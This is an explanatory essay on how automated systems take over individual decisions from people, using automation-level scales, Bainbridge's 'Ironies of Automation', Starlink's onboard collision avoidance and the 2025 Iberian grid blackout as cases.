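# How decisions pass from people to machines as technical systems grow more complex

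## What it means for a machine to decide, and why its share might grow

An automated decision is a choice between possible actions that takes effect without a person choosing or approving it in that instance. For example, once a shop owner has chosen which payment cards to accept, the card terminal accepts or refuses each card a customer presents. The terminal makes all the individual decisions, which are choices about single events. The owner makes the policy decision, which is the choice of a rule, threshold or limit that governs many individual decisions.

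Power grids, stock exchanges, satellite fleets, cloud services, airliners and robotaxis all depend on machines to make decisions that people once made or would otherwise have to make. A recent addition is the AI agent, a program built on an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. A common claim is that machines make a larger share of the decisions in all these systems as the systems become more complex. Complexity here means the number of parts in a system and of interactions between them. A single task can be difficult without being complex in this sense. Chess is hard, but a game has at most 32 pieces, and a player chooses one move at a time.

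The card example comes from *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the ICO, the British data protection regulator. The ICO classifies it differently, attributing the decision to the owner because the terminal only applies a rule. It contrasts the terminal with a lettings platform that evaluates a person's letting history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour and then allows or blocks the lease. Lawyers have their own reasons for asking where the judgment happened, and European law has its own tests. For counting who decides what, it is more useful to ask the cruder question of whether a person chose or approved in that instance.

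### Counting decisions

The automated share is the number of automated individual decisions divided by all individual decisions of the same kind in the same period. It depends heavily on which decisions are grouped as the same kind. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a car that asks its driver to confirm every lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to step in. Suppose that on one trip the car makes 20 lane changes, 5 changes of route and 1 emergency stop, and the driver never overrides it. The automated share is 0% for lane changes and 100% for routing and for braking. Pooling the three gives 6 out of 26, or 23%. Including each small steering correction brings the figure close to 100%, because there are thousands of them. The driver may also be able to adjust the emergency brake's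 sensitivity, but that is a policy decision and belongs in none of these figures.

The automated share of decisions also depends on what counts as a decision. If every check counts, a controller that checks a temperature a hundred times a second makes a hundred decisions a second, nearly all of them to do nothing. A newer controller that checks a thousand times a second makes ten times as many. This raises the automated share when human and machine decisions are counted together, even though neither controller has taken any work from a person.

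The claim that machines decide more and more can mean three things. The first is that the number of automated decisions is growing. This is the easiest to satisfy, but it shows little about people's role, since the number of human decisions may be growing just as fast. The second is that the automated share of all decisions is growing. The third is that machines make a growing share of the decisions that matter. Measuring this requires giving each decision a weight, such as the harm a mistake would cause, and dividing the total weight of automated decisions by the total weight of all decisions. The weighted and unweighted shares can differ widely. If a machine makes 990 decisions of weight 1 and people make 10 decisions of weight 1,000, the automated share is 99% but the weighted share is 9%.

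### The capacity argument

The simplest argument that machines' share of decisions might grow is arithmetic. Suppose the people who run a system can make C decisions a day and the system needs D. If D is no larger than C, people can make all of them, and none has to be automated. If D is larger, people make at most C of them, so a fraction of at least 1 − C/D is either automated or left unmade.

Suppose that decisions arise from pairs of parts, such as two vehicles that might collide or two programs that need the same memory. A system of n parts has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so doubling the parts roughly quadruples the pairs. Suppose also that each pair needs one decision every hundred days, and that the staff can handle 50 decisions a day.

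| Parts | Pairs | Decisions needed per day | Least fraction automated or unmade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.45 | 0% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 49.5 | 0% |
| 200 | 19,900 | 199 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,995 | 99% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The staff can barely handle the load at a hundred parts, and can handle only a quarter of the load at two hundred.

The argument assumes a fixed staff, but people's share of decisions also falls if the operator hires in proportion to the number of parts. The thousand-part system then has ten times the staff, and people still reach only a tenth of the decisions, because the number of decisions grows with the square of the number of parts.

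The other two assumptions matter more. One is that nobody groups decisions, but a person can often settle a thousand events at once by closing a road or setting a limit. The other is that nobody redesigns the system so that the decisions stop arising. A roundabout, for example, removes most of the choices that a traffic light has to make. Engineers also work hard to keep parts from interacting. If each part affects only k others, however large the system gets, there are nk/2 pairs. Demand then grows in proportion to n, and a staff that grows at the same rate keeps up. Whether the pair formula describes a particular system is therefore an empirical question, and the answer should differ between, say, objects that cross each other's paths freely and machines that sit behind separate switches.

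Even where the assumptions hold, the result is a lower bound on decisions that are either automated or unmade, and organisations leave a great many decisions unmade.

Time pressure also shifts decisions to machines, and does so more directly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that if a failure in an industrial plant calls for more separate actions than anyone can take in the time available, the plant must take some of them automatically. When a failure unfolds within a few seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, people have time for effectively none of them. Bainbridge concluded that a reliable automatic response is then necessary whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

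### The engineers' version

Engineers have a version of the claim that doesn't use the arithmetic. TRIZ, a theory of invention that Genrich Altshuller founded in the Soviet Union, includes a list of patterns that technical systems are supposed to follow as they develop. According to *Patterns of Evolution*, a history from within the TRIZ community, Altshuller wanted these patterns to make prediction possible as well as describe the past. One pattern, which the international TRIZ association defines in MATRIZ's *Trend of decreasing human involvement*, is that humans perform fewer of a system's functions as the system evolves. Before the system exists, a person does everything. The technology then takes over transmission, the energy source, the control system and decision-making, typically in that order.

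Personal transport is the usual example, and *Simplified Trend System for TRIZ Beginners* (Jantschgi, 2021) uses it to teach the stages. A bicycle chain carries the rider's force to the wheel. An engine replaces the rider's legs, cruise control holds the speed, and a driverless taxi also chooses the route.

Many machines fit this sequence, but MATRIZ's *Trends of engineering systems evolution (TESE)* makes a broader claim. It bases the whole family of trends on an analysis of thousands of patents and calls them "statistically valid for all categories of engineering systems". It also allows a system to skip stages and occasionally return to one, while holding that the overall direction is "always predetermined". With those allowances, it is hard to think of a case that would count against the trend. Patents are also odd evidence for it, because they record what inventors thought worth protecting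 and don't show how people and machines divided the work once the thing was in use. Without better evidence, the trend is a generalisation from chosen examples.

The TRIZ researchers Schollmeyer and Tamuzs (2019) make a similar complaint about Altshuller's original eight laws. In *Deducing Altshuller's Laws of Evolution of Technical Systems*, they argue that "mere induction from past examples" cannot justify advice about future systems, and they note that some influential twentieth-century patents contradict some of the laws. They instead derive the laws from the concept of a useful artificial system in a competitive world with scarce resources. This gives the laws a better basis but makes them conditional. If machines replace people because that saves a scarce resource, the pressure could favor people where human attention is plentiful or a machine's mistakes do serious damage.

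Another TRIZ trend can eliminate decisions instead of passing them to machines. Young systems acquire parts, such as the thermostat and then the timer of a heating system, but according to MATRIZ's *Trend of increasing degree of trimming*, mature systems start to shed them. When a function disappears, neither a person nor a machine makes its decisions any more. The capacity argument depends on ruling out this kind of redesign.

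### Between a person and a machine

People and machines share many decisions, and engineers have been trying to describe these arrangements since at least 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what each does better. On his list, people were better at improvising, inductive reasoning and judgment, while machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and deduction. The list became outdated as sensors and computers improved.

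In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale with ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a machine acting without telling anyone. They were studying remotely operated underwater vehicles with mechanical arms, particularly supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and watches a machine that does the controlling. Sheridan later wrote in his textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and was never meant as guidance for designers. The table paraphrases the scale's best-known wording, which dates from 2000, and adds a column that applies the definition of an automated decision.

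| Level | What the computer does | Automated decision? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | No |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | No |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Yes, unless the person vetoes |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Yes |
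| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Yes |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Yes |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Yes |

A single number turned out to be too coarse to describe how automated a system is. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A smoke alarm automates the first two almost completely and leaves the householder to choose whether to fight the fire or leave. A count of automated decisions covers the third stage, so it can miss a large change in the first two. A person who picks from three options selected by a computer is still deciding, but about less than before.

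The break between levels 5 and 6 in the table matches the common distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. With a human in the loop, the action does not happen until a person gives an input. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux call the first a gate and the second a switch, and point out that the ten-level scale treats this difference in kind as just one more step. If the person does nothing, no action follows at level 5, but the machine goes ahead at level 6. By this test, a clerk who approves every suggestion without reading it is still in the loop, and an alert supervisor who has not needed to intervene for a year is on the loop.

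The clerk shows why the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people more than it should. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain in *Humanwashing* that it has become a way of making a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. They distinguish a control loop, where signals come in from sensors and instructions go back to motors and valves, from the everyday sense of keeping a colleague informed. In their view, software that scores applicants or sorts cases has no control loop. That seems right for scoring software but less so for a power station or an aircraft, where the loop is physical and one can ask whether a person is part of it. The European Union's data protection supervisor agrees with them on the practical point, warning that simply adding a human to the process does not inherently ensure better outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

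### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge had given the reasons four decades earlier. *Ironies of Automation* describes designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and try to automate as much of the operator's work as they can specify. The operator is left with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", an arbitrary collection that nobody chose because people would be good at it. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

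A handover is the passing of control from machine to person, or back, while the system is running. Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few actions, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct, so the process swings around its target. These skills fade without use, and an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. Skill loss is this decline in a person's ability to do a task that a machine now usually does. It matters most when an operator takes over, because that normally happens when something has gone wrong, and an abnormal process needs more skill than a normal one.

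Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. They come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in seconds can't do this, and so acts on very little information.

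Monitoring an automatic system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the drift is too large to correct.

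Bainbridge saw a more serious problem in making a person check these decisions, since the owner installed the computer because it makes them better and faster than a person. Nobody can check them in real time, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgment that the owner found inadequate. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." A natural way to cope is to go along with the machine. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to report, without checking other evidence. Bainbridge reasoned mostly from studies of process plants and cockpits, but experimenters have since measured how well supervisors perform.

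None of this justifies a return to manual control. Bainbridge cites simulator work by Ephrath and Young in which people did better by hand when they had one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a full cockpit, where they had more to do. That fits the argument about capacity, since a machine's help is most useful where there is most to do. But it also means that difficult decisions left to people should be most common in the systems with most reason to automate. The decisions that stay with people there will tend to be rare, urgent and serious if wrong, so the automated share can approach 100% while the weighted share stays well below it.

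Bainbridge's modest suggestions were that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impossible, practise on a simulator, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Plants that rarely need human intervention may have to spend the most on training their operators.

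## Satellites that steer clear of collisions by themselves

The capacity argument should apply best to objects that cross each other's paths freely, as satellites in low Earth orbit do. The largest fleet in low Earth orbit is Starlink, which the American company SpaceX runs to provide internet access. It has more than 10,000 of the roughly 16,000 working spacecraft in orbit, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026). The individual decision here is whether a satellite should move to avoid a particular object. Starlink satellites make this decision on board, while at many other operators a person still makes it.

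### Predicting a close approach

The US Space Force tracks satellites and debris and predicts which pairs will pass close to each other. When it finds such a pair, it sends the operator a conjunction data message, which gives the two objects' predicted positions and velocities at closest approach and the uncertainty in each prediction.

The uncertainty matters as much as the predicted miss distance. In a simplified case, the prediction error has the same typical size σ in every direction across the path, and σ is much larger than R, the combined radius of the two objects. If the predicted miss distance is d, the probability of collision is roughly

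P ≈ (R²/2σ²) × e^(−d²/2σ²)

The table applies this to two objects with a combined radius of 10 metres and a predicted miss of 300 metres.

| Typical error (σ) | Probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 1 in 21,000 |
| 200 m | 1 in 2,500 |
| 100 m | 1 in 18,000 |
| 50 m | 1 in 3 billion |

When tracking is poor, the objects could be almost anywhere, so the estimated probability of a collision is low. As tracking improves, the estimate first rises, then falls enough to end the alert if the objects are going to miss each other. An operator who waits for better data will often find that the danger has gone, but has less time to act if it hasn't.

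According to *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026), operators assess about two alerts per satellite per week by hand after filtering. They usually move a spacecraft if the probability of collision reaches 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100,000 if there are people on board. *CAMmary* (2025), a review of avoidance methods, says that operators study the alert, often calculate their own satellite's orbit more precisely, and then decide. Computers do most of the work before that decision. Even so, *Collision avoidance*, a page from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), notes that many organisations keep analysts on call around the clock for the final yes or no.

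### Aeolus and Starlink 44

In late August 2019, US tracking data showed that Aeolus, a wind-measuring satellite of the European Space Agency (ESA), might come dangerously close to Starlink 44 on Monday, 2 September. According to ESA's (2019) account, its debris specialists watched the probability of a collision rise and contacted SpaceX on Wednesday, 28 August, when it was about 1 in 50,000. SpaceX replied within a day that it did not plan to move its satellite. On Thursday evening the probability passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000.

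ESA prepared a manoeuvre to raise Aeolus by 350 metres and kept monitoring the risk. On Sunday, with the probability of a collision at around 1 in 1,000, it decided to go ahead. Aeolus fired its thrusters three times on Monday morning, half an orbit before the predicted approach, and contacted the ground as expected afterwards.

SpaceX's staff missed the later messages about the higher collision probability because of what the company said was a bug in its on-call paging system. SpaceX said it would otherwise have worked out with ESA which satellite should move. The bug did little harm because SpaceX had already told ESA that Starlink 44 would stay on its predicted path. It could have been more serious if SpaceX had been planning a manoeuvre of its own.

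Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, called negotiation by email "archaic" and said it could not cope with growing traffic. ESA announced plans to automate the whole process, from the first warning to the commands sent to the satellite.

### How a Starlink satellite decides

Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, including engineers from NASA and SpaceX, describe the Starlink system in detail in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (2023). The satellites used the same US screening service as everyone else, which ran every eight hours, but SpaceX asked it to search a large volume around each predicted path. Each satellite therefore received data on objects already in its way and on objects it would meet only if it moved.

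About every ten minutes, the onboard software recalculates the satellite's position and predicts its path for the next 48 hours. If the satellite is going to drift out of its assigned slot, the software plans a correction and checks the new path against the data on nearby objects. If any of them poses too high a risk, it changes the path and checks again until one passes. In the last 12 hours before a planned manoeuvre, only the collision-avoidance part of the software may change the plan. The satellite sends the plan to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity and usually carries it out within about five hours of finalising it.

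Nobody approves the manoeuvre, which puts the system at about level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. People at SpaceX still choose the risk threshold and negotiate with other operators.

Most of the reported failures come from bad data. SpaceX's latest six-monthly filing with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses Starlink, lists 22 events between December 2025 and May 2026 in which a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended (SpaceX, 2026). In 19 of them, predictions for the other object were late, inconsistent or inaccurate. In the other three, an outage of Space-Track.org, the website that distributes the warnings, delayed a message. SpaceX classified these events itself, but the results fit an earlier filing, in which Space Intel Report counted 100 such events in the half-year to November 2024. In 93 of those, a warning arrived too late, in some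 cases during geomagnetic storms that changed the drag on satellites.

A long failure of the whole system would be more serious. *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025) estimates that if all satellites stopped manoeuvring and controlling their orientation, an approach that could destroy a Starlink satellite would occur about every six days.

### What the counts show

SpaceX's filings give the number of avoidance manoeuvres in each half-year. The last figure in the table comes from the July 2026 filing, and the others come from press coverage of earlier filings.

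| Half-year ending | Manoeuvres | Per day | Probability that triggers a manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 25,299 | 140 | 1 in 100,000 |
| May 2024 | nearly 50,000 | 270 | 1 in 1 million |
| November 2024 | 50,666 | 280 | 1 in 1 million |
| May 2025 | 144,404 | 790 | 3 in 10 million |
| November 2025 | 148,696 | 810 | 3 in 10 million |
| May 2026 | 207,152 | 1,140 | 3 in 10 million |

In the latest period, first-generation satellites made 65,137 manoeuvres and second-generation satellites made 142,015. Together that is one every 76 seconds.

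Part of the rise comes from a policy decision. *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026) calls the threshold both a policy variable and a safety variable, since lowering it makes satellites act on more approaches even if traffic stays the same. In the simplified formula, with a typical error of 200 metres, the collision probability exceeds the industry norm of 1 in 10,000 when an object passes within about 450 metres, and exceeds 3 in 10 million when it passes within about 820 metres. A circle with the larger radius has 3.3 times the area, so about 3.3 times as many objects would pass through it. The real factor depends on how well each object is tracked.

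*SpaceX Starlink satellites made 50,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers in the past 6 months* (Pultarova, 2024) cites an estimate by Hugh Lewis, a British professor of astronautics, that the satellites would have made about 25,000 maneuvers in the half-year to May 2024 without that year's change in threshold. The number had stayed near that level for a year, although the fleet was growing. Lewis suspected this was because high solar activity had thickened the upper atmosphere and cleared debris from Starlink's altitude.

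The jump from 50,666 to 144,404 is harder to interpret. SpaceX lowered the threshold again, which makes it difficult to draw conclusions about the orbital environment, as de Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*. The 50,666 may also be an undercount. SpaceX reported it as about 35 manoeuvres per satellite per year, which implies only 2,900 satellites at a time when Starlink had some 7,000. At that rate the full fleet would have made about 122,000, which would account for most of the jump. However, *Starlink Constellation* (2026) used tracking data to identify about 197 avoidance movements a day in five major groups of orbits, and considers this consistent with a reported 275 a day for the whole fleet.

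The last two changes in the count are easier to interpret because the threshold stayed at 3 in 10 million, as Alta Grove's *SpaceX* confirms for the half-year to November 2025. The count rose by only 3% in that period, despite the growing fleet, and by 39% in the next. SpaceX's averages per satellite imply that the fleet grew by about 19% between those two periods. If the count were proportional to the square of the fleet's size, as the pair formula predicts, it would have risen by 41%. The latest rise is close to that prediction, but the earlier 3% rise doesn't fit the formula. SpaceX was also due to lower about 4,400 satellites to a new altitude during 2026, and its latest filing mentions additional criteria for miss distance but doesn't give the number of manoeuvres they caused. Many of the encounters are with other operators' satellites, whose numbers are growing too. Crowding probably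 explains much of the latest rise, but these figures can't show how much.

The filings can't show a rising automated share either, because they count manoeuvres without separating the decisions made by people from those made by machines. If onboard software made every avoidance decision in both 2024 and 2026, the automated share was 100% in both years, however much the count grew. Comparing operators is more informative, since the largest fleet automates the decision and many smaller ones use analysts. But this comparison doesn't show that overload forced the change to automation. Hejduk and colleagues trace Starlink's method to the start of the constellation, so SpaceX seems to have automated before the workload grew heavy.

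### Could people do it?

If a person needed 15 minutes to review and approve each manoeuvre, the 1,140 manoeuvres a day would take 285 hours, or about 36 eight-hour shifts. The 15 minutes is an assumption, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. If each employee worked 220 shifts a year, SpaceX would need about 60 people, which it could afford. Analysts also have to review approaches that don't lead to a manoeuvre, so the manual workload described earlier, two alerts per satellite per week, would raise the number to about 145. If each manoeuvre took a full working day, SpaceX would need about 1,900 people for the manoeuvres alone.

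At these counts, manual approval would take a lot of work but would still be possible, and a less cautious threshold would make it less work. It would be impossible only if people had to approve every ten-minute check, because the fleet makes about 1.4 million of them a day.

SpaceX offers speed as another reason. Its *Stargaze* describes a Starlink satellite's encounter in late 2025 with another operator's satellite that was not sharing its planned trajectory. The two were due to pass about 9,000 metres apart until the other satellite manoeuvred five hours beforehand, which cut the distance to about 60 metres. Stargaze, a tracking system that uses the navigation cameras on Starlink satellites, detected the change, and the Starlink satellite planned its own manoeuvre within an hour. SpaceX says the response might have failed if it had required human approval. But five hours is long enough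 for someone on duty to approve a manoeuvre. Faster detection mattered more here, because a warning system that took several hours to process new data would have used up most of the time. Still, the Aeolus episode shows that someone on call can miss a message for days.

Even reliable automation leaves a risk that grows with the number of manoeuvres. Lewis told Pultarova in 2026 that each manoeuvre reduces the probability of collision to about one in a million, and that Starlink might reach a million manoeuvres in total by June 2027. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one collision over a million manoeuvres would be 63%. That is probably too high, because a satellite that manoeuvres when the risk reaches 3 in 10 million shouldn't accept a remaining risk of one in a million. If the remaining risk is never more than 3 in 10 million, the chance is at most 26%. Both figures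 depend on the accuracy of the predictions. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international space safety association, told Pultarova that satellites are often "dodging ghosts" because changes in air drag are hard to predict.

### Who moves when two operators meet

Debris can't manoeuvre, so satellites have to avoid it. When two satellites can both manoeuvre, their operators need to agree on which one will, or the satellites may move into each other's path. SpaceX and NASA have a standing agreement that Starlink satellites make all the avoidance manoeuvres. In return, NASA announces its own manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and keeps to the announced path.

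When other operators' satellites pass through Starlink's orbits on the way to their own, SpaceX usually divides responsibility for avoiding collisions by time. The other operator is responsible well before a close approach, and SpaceX takes over nearer the time. If the other satellite doesn't move, or doesn't move far enough, the Starlink satellite can still move. The operators don't have to contact each other each time. Outside such agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink "fewer than 20 times" in the latest half-year, according to SpaceX's filing.

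Some operators provide neither trajectories nor contact details. The filing contains complaints particularly about Chinese and Russian operators, and about files giving trajectories that the satellites could not physically follow. If SpaceX can't reach an operator, it moves its own satellite. The United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs has also passed messages between operators when one refused to deal directly with a private company. Starlink also adds to other operators' difficulties. Pultarova's 2024 article cites a study by the Commercial Space Operations Center, an American tracking company, which found that a manoeuvre can leave a satellite up to 40 km from its forecast position and disturb forecasts for several days.

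The FCC has begun to address the missing data with new licensing rules, adopted on 22 July 2026, that require satellite operators to share where their satellites are and where they are going, according to the FCC and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The rules don't settle which operator should move its satellite, and they can't by themselves bind an operator that never seeks US approval.

Collisions are harder to avoid when two automated fleets share the same orbits. Each satellite may settle its plans too late for the other to take them into account, so both may dodge at once. Assigning responsibility to one fleet doesn't fully solve this, because the other may be making a routine correction at the same moment. Hejduk and colleagues designed a trial of a solution with Starling, a group of four NASA satellites that also plan their own manoeuvres. A computer on the ground would check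 each new trajectory against the others in less than a minute.

The designers first considered accepting only trajectories that created no dangerous approach. They rejected this because the burden would have fallen on whichever operator submitted the next update, which would have rewarded operators who updated rarely. They also rejected a central program that would assign responsibility, because operators would have to disclose private details and obey a common authority. Instead, each operator would claim or refuse responsibility for an approach on a shared board, and licensing agencies could audit the record later. During the trial, planned for January to September 2024, people would monitor the system, be able to stop it, and handle any serious approach by hand.

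Lewis prefers to keep the fleets apart so that these decisions don't arise. But a company that fills an altitude first could then keep everyone else out, and someone would have to decide who gets which orbits.

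## Power grids and the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal

Some decisions on a power grid have to take effect within a tenth of a second, whereas a Starlink satellite usually has hours to avoid a collision. On 28 April 2025 the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in about 90 seconds, and some 55 million people lost power. Investigators have since reconstructed what machines and people did that day, in places to the millisecond.

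### How fast each decision has to be

A grid stores very little energy, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. Generators across continental Europe turn in step and produce a current that alternates at 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). When a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down slightly and the frequency falls. The table gives typical response times.

| Decision | Who makes it | Typical time |
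|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a faulty line or an endangered generator | A protective relay, which opens a switch when a measurement passes a set limit | About 0.1 seconds |
| Cut off some customers because the frequency is too low (load shedding) | Relays in local substations | A fraction of a second |
| Adjust the voltage at a power station | An automatic regulator | Up to a few seconds |
| Change power stations' output to steady the frequency | Automatic controllers | Up to 30 seconds |
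| Reconnect a line or reduce exports | Control-room operators | Minutes |
| Start another power station | Operators and the station's staff | Often hours |

In the first four rows, people set the limits and machines make practically all the individual decisions. Machines have done so for decades, so the automated share had little room to rise as grids added solar and wind farms. Engineers automated these decisions because they had to be made quickly, as in Bainbridge's example of the nuclear reactor, and the number of decisions had little influence.

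### Voltage and reactive power

The Iberian grid failed because its voltage rose too high. Voltage on an alternating-current grid is affected by reactive power, a measure of the energy that moves back and forth without doing useful work. A coil stores this energy in its magnetic field and returns it, twice in every cycle. A capacitor does the same with an electric field, but at the opposite moments, so the two can cancel out. By convention, coils consume reactive power and capacitors produce it. Consumption lowers the voltage nearby and production raises it, as Bialek explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2026).

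A transmission line acts as both. Its net production of reactive power is roughly

Q ≈ bV² − xI²

where V is the voltage, I is the current, and b and x depend on the line. If the current halves, the second term falls to a quarter while the first barely changes. A lightly loaded line therefore pushes the voltage up.

A shunt reactor is a large coil that operators connect to the grid to consume reactive power and lower the voltage. It is either on or off, so it changes the voltage in steps. Power stations with large rotating generators can adjust their reactive power smoothly. Solar and wind farms can do the same through the inverters that convert their output to alternating current, but under Spanish rules most of them kept reactive power at a fixed proportion of output, whatever the voltage.

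Reactive power is also hard to transmit over long distances, so the equipment that controls voltage has to be near where it is needed. On 28 April, most of Spain's solar and wind generation was in the south-west, and few of the power stations that could adjust the voltage in that region were running.

### The half-hour before

At 12:03, power and voltage in Spain and Portugal began to swing 0.63 times a second. This lasted about five minutes, and investigators later traced it to the controls of a plant in the province of Badajoz. At 12:19 a slower swing began, which lasted three minutes. Generators in Iberia sped up while those in eastern Europe slowed down, and then the reverse, a pattern European engineers knew well.

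Operators at Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, tried to damp the swings by reconnecting idle lines, reducing exports to France and switching a direct-current link with France to a constant flow. These measures followed a protocol shared with the French operator and succeeded, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. But reconnecting lines and cutting exports also reduced the current in each line, which raised the voltage.

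Because the voltage had dipped during the swings, the operators also switched off eight shunt reactors between 12:04 and 12:24. The voltage began a general rise at 12:22, and between 12:26 and 12:28 the operators switched on five reactors, including three they had switched off minutes earlier. By 12:30 the voltage on the main 400-kilovolt (kV) network was between 410 and 420 kV and falling. The switching log appears in the Spanish government's report, which the prime minister's office published in June 2025.

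### Ninety seconds

At 12:32:00 the voltage began to rise again across the whole Spanish network as large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts (MW) in 48 seconds. These plants consumed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so that consumption fell too. Rooftop solar panels also began to disconnect, and neither Red Eléctrica nor the local network companies could monitor most of them.

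| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation behind it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnect, 928 MW |
| 12:33:18 | Voltage passes Spain's limit of 435 kV and plants disconnect in a cascade |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
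| 12:33:20 | Automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, still exporting, disconnects |

Each disconnection made the next more likely. According to La Moncloa, the plants behind the Granada transformer were consuming 165 megavars of reactive power when they disconnected. The grid lost that consumption, and the lines that had carried the plants' output now carried less power. Both effects raised the voltage, which disconnected more plants.

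### Could an operator have stopped it?

At 12:32, about 42% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was not connected, which ENTSO-E attributes to the processing time that manual switching requires.

The log from earlier that half-hour gives a rough idea of this time. The voltage started to climb at 12:22, and the operators had switched on the first reactor after four minutes and the fifth after six. From 12:32:00, they had 78 seconds before the voltage passed 435 kV. The earlier rise stayed within limits and didn't call for haste, so they could probably have switched a reactor faster in an emergency.

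But they would first have had to recognise the emergency. At the Olmedilla substation, the voltage climbed almost steadily from 413 to 428 kV in 57 seconds. At that rate, an alarm set to 420 kV, the upper limit in Portugal, would have sounded after about 27 seconds and left them about 50 seconds to act. An alarm set to Spain's own limit of 435 kV would have sounded as the cascade began, six seconds before the last link to France disconnected.

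In France, about half the shunt reactors can connect automatically if the voltage rises quickly. Spain had none that could. The 78 seconds are a very good reason to automate the decision to connect a reactor, but the operators' workload is not, since the log lists 13 reactor operations in 24 minutes, which people can handle.

Automatic switching of shunt reactors might still not have prevented the blackout. The expert panel's simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, but those reserves can come from power stations as well as from reactors. Red Eléctrica argues in *The SO presents its report* (2025) that reactors cannot replace equipment that adjusts continuously to the voltage. This is true in general, but Red Eléctrica also has an interest in making the argument because its own reactors were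 idle.

### Automatic devices that made things worse

Machines made nearly every decision in those 90 seconds, and several kinds of automatic equipment helped to bring the grid down.

Protective relays disconnected some generators too early. The relay at the Granada transformer responded to high voltage on the generators' side, while the main grid on the other side was at 417.9 kV, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. Some relays elsewhere had thresholds below the legal minimum. Others acted instantly, although a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. Red Eléctrica counts at least nine incorrect disconnections, and Digital Substation, a trade publication, counts at least ten. Operators plan a grid to survive the loss of any single element, so nine losses in quick succession far exceed what it is planned to withstand.

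A relay protects one owner's equipment. If its threshold is too high, the owner may lose a transformer, whereas a threshold that is too low loses the owner some sales each time the relay disconnects the plant unnecessarily. Owners therefore have some reason to set thresholds low, but when many of them do, the grid as a whole bears most of the harm.

The solar and wind plants that kept their reactive power in fixed proportion to their output did what the rules required. When such a plant halved its output, it also halved its consumption of reactive power, even if the voltage was already too high. In Portugal, solar and wind plants larger than 1 MW help to control the voltage. Bialek notes that Portugal had no voltage problem until the collapse in Spain brought down the Portuguese grid.

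Load shedding also worked as designed. It cuts off customers to correct a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency. Spain's scheme has six steps, the first at 49 Hz and the last at 48 Hz, and the frequency fell through all six in 1.44 seconds. By then the grid was short of generation, but only because high voltage was disconnecting the generators. The customers who lost power had been holding the voltage down by consuming reactive power and loading the lines, so cutting them off raised it further. Even so, investigators found that blocking the scheme would not have prevented the blackout.

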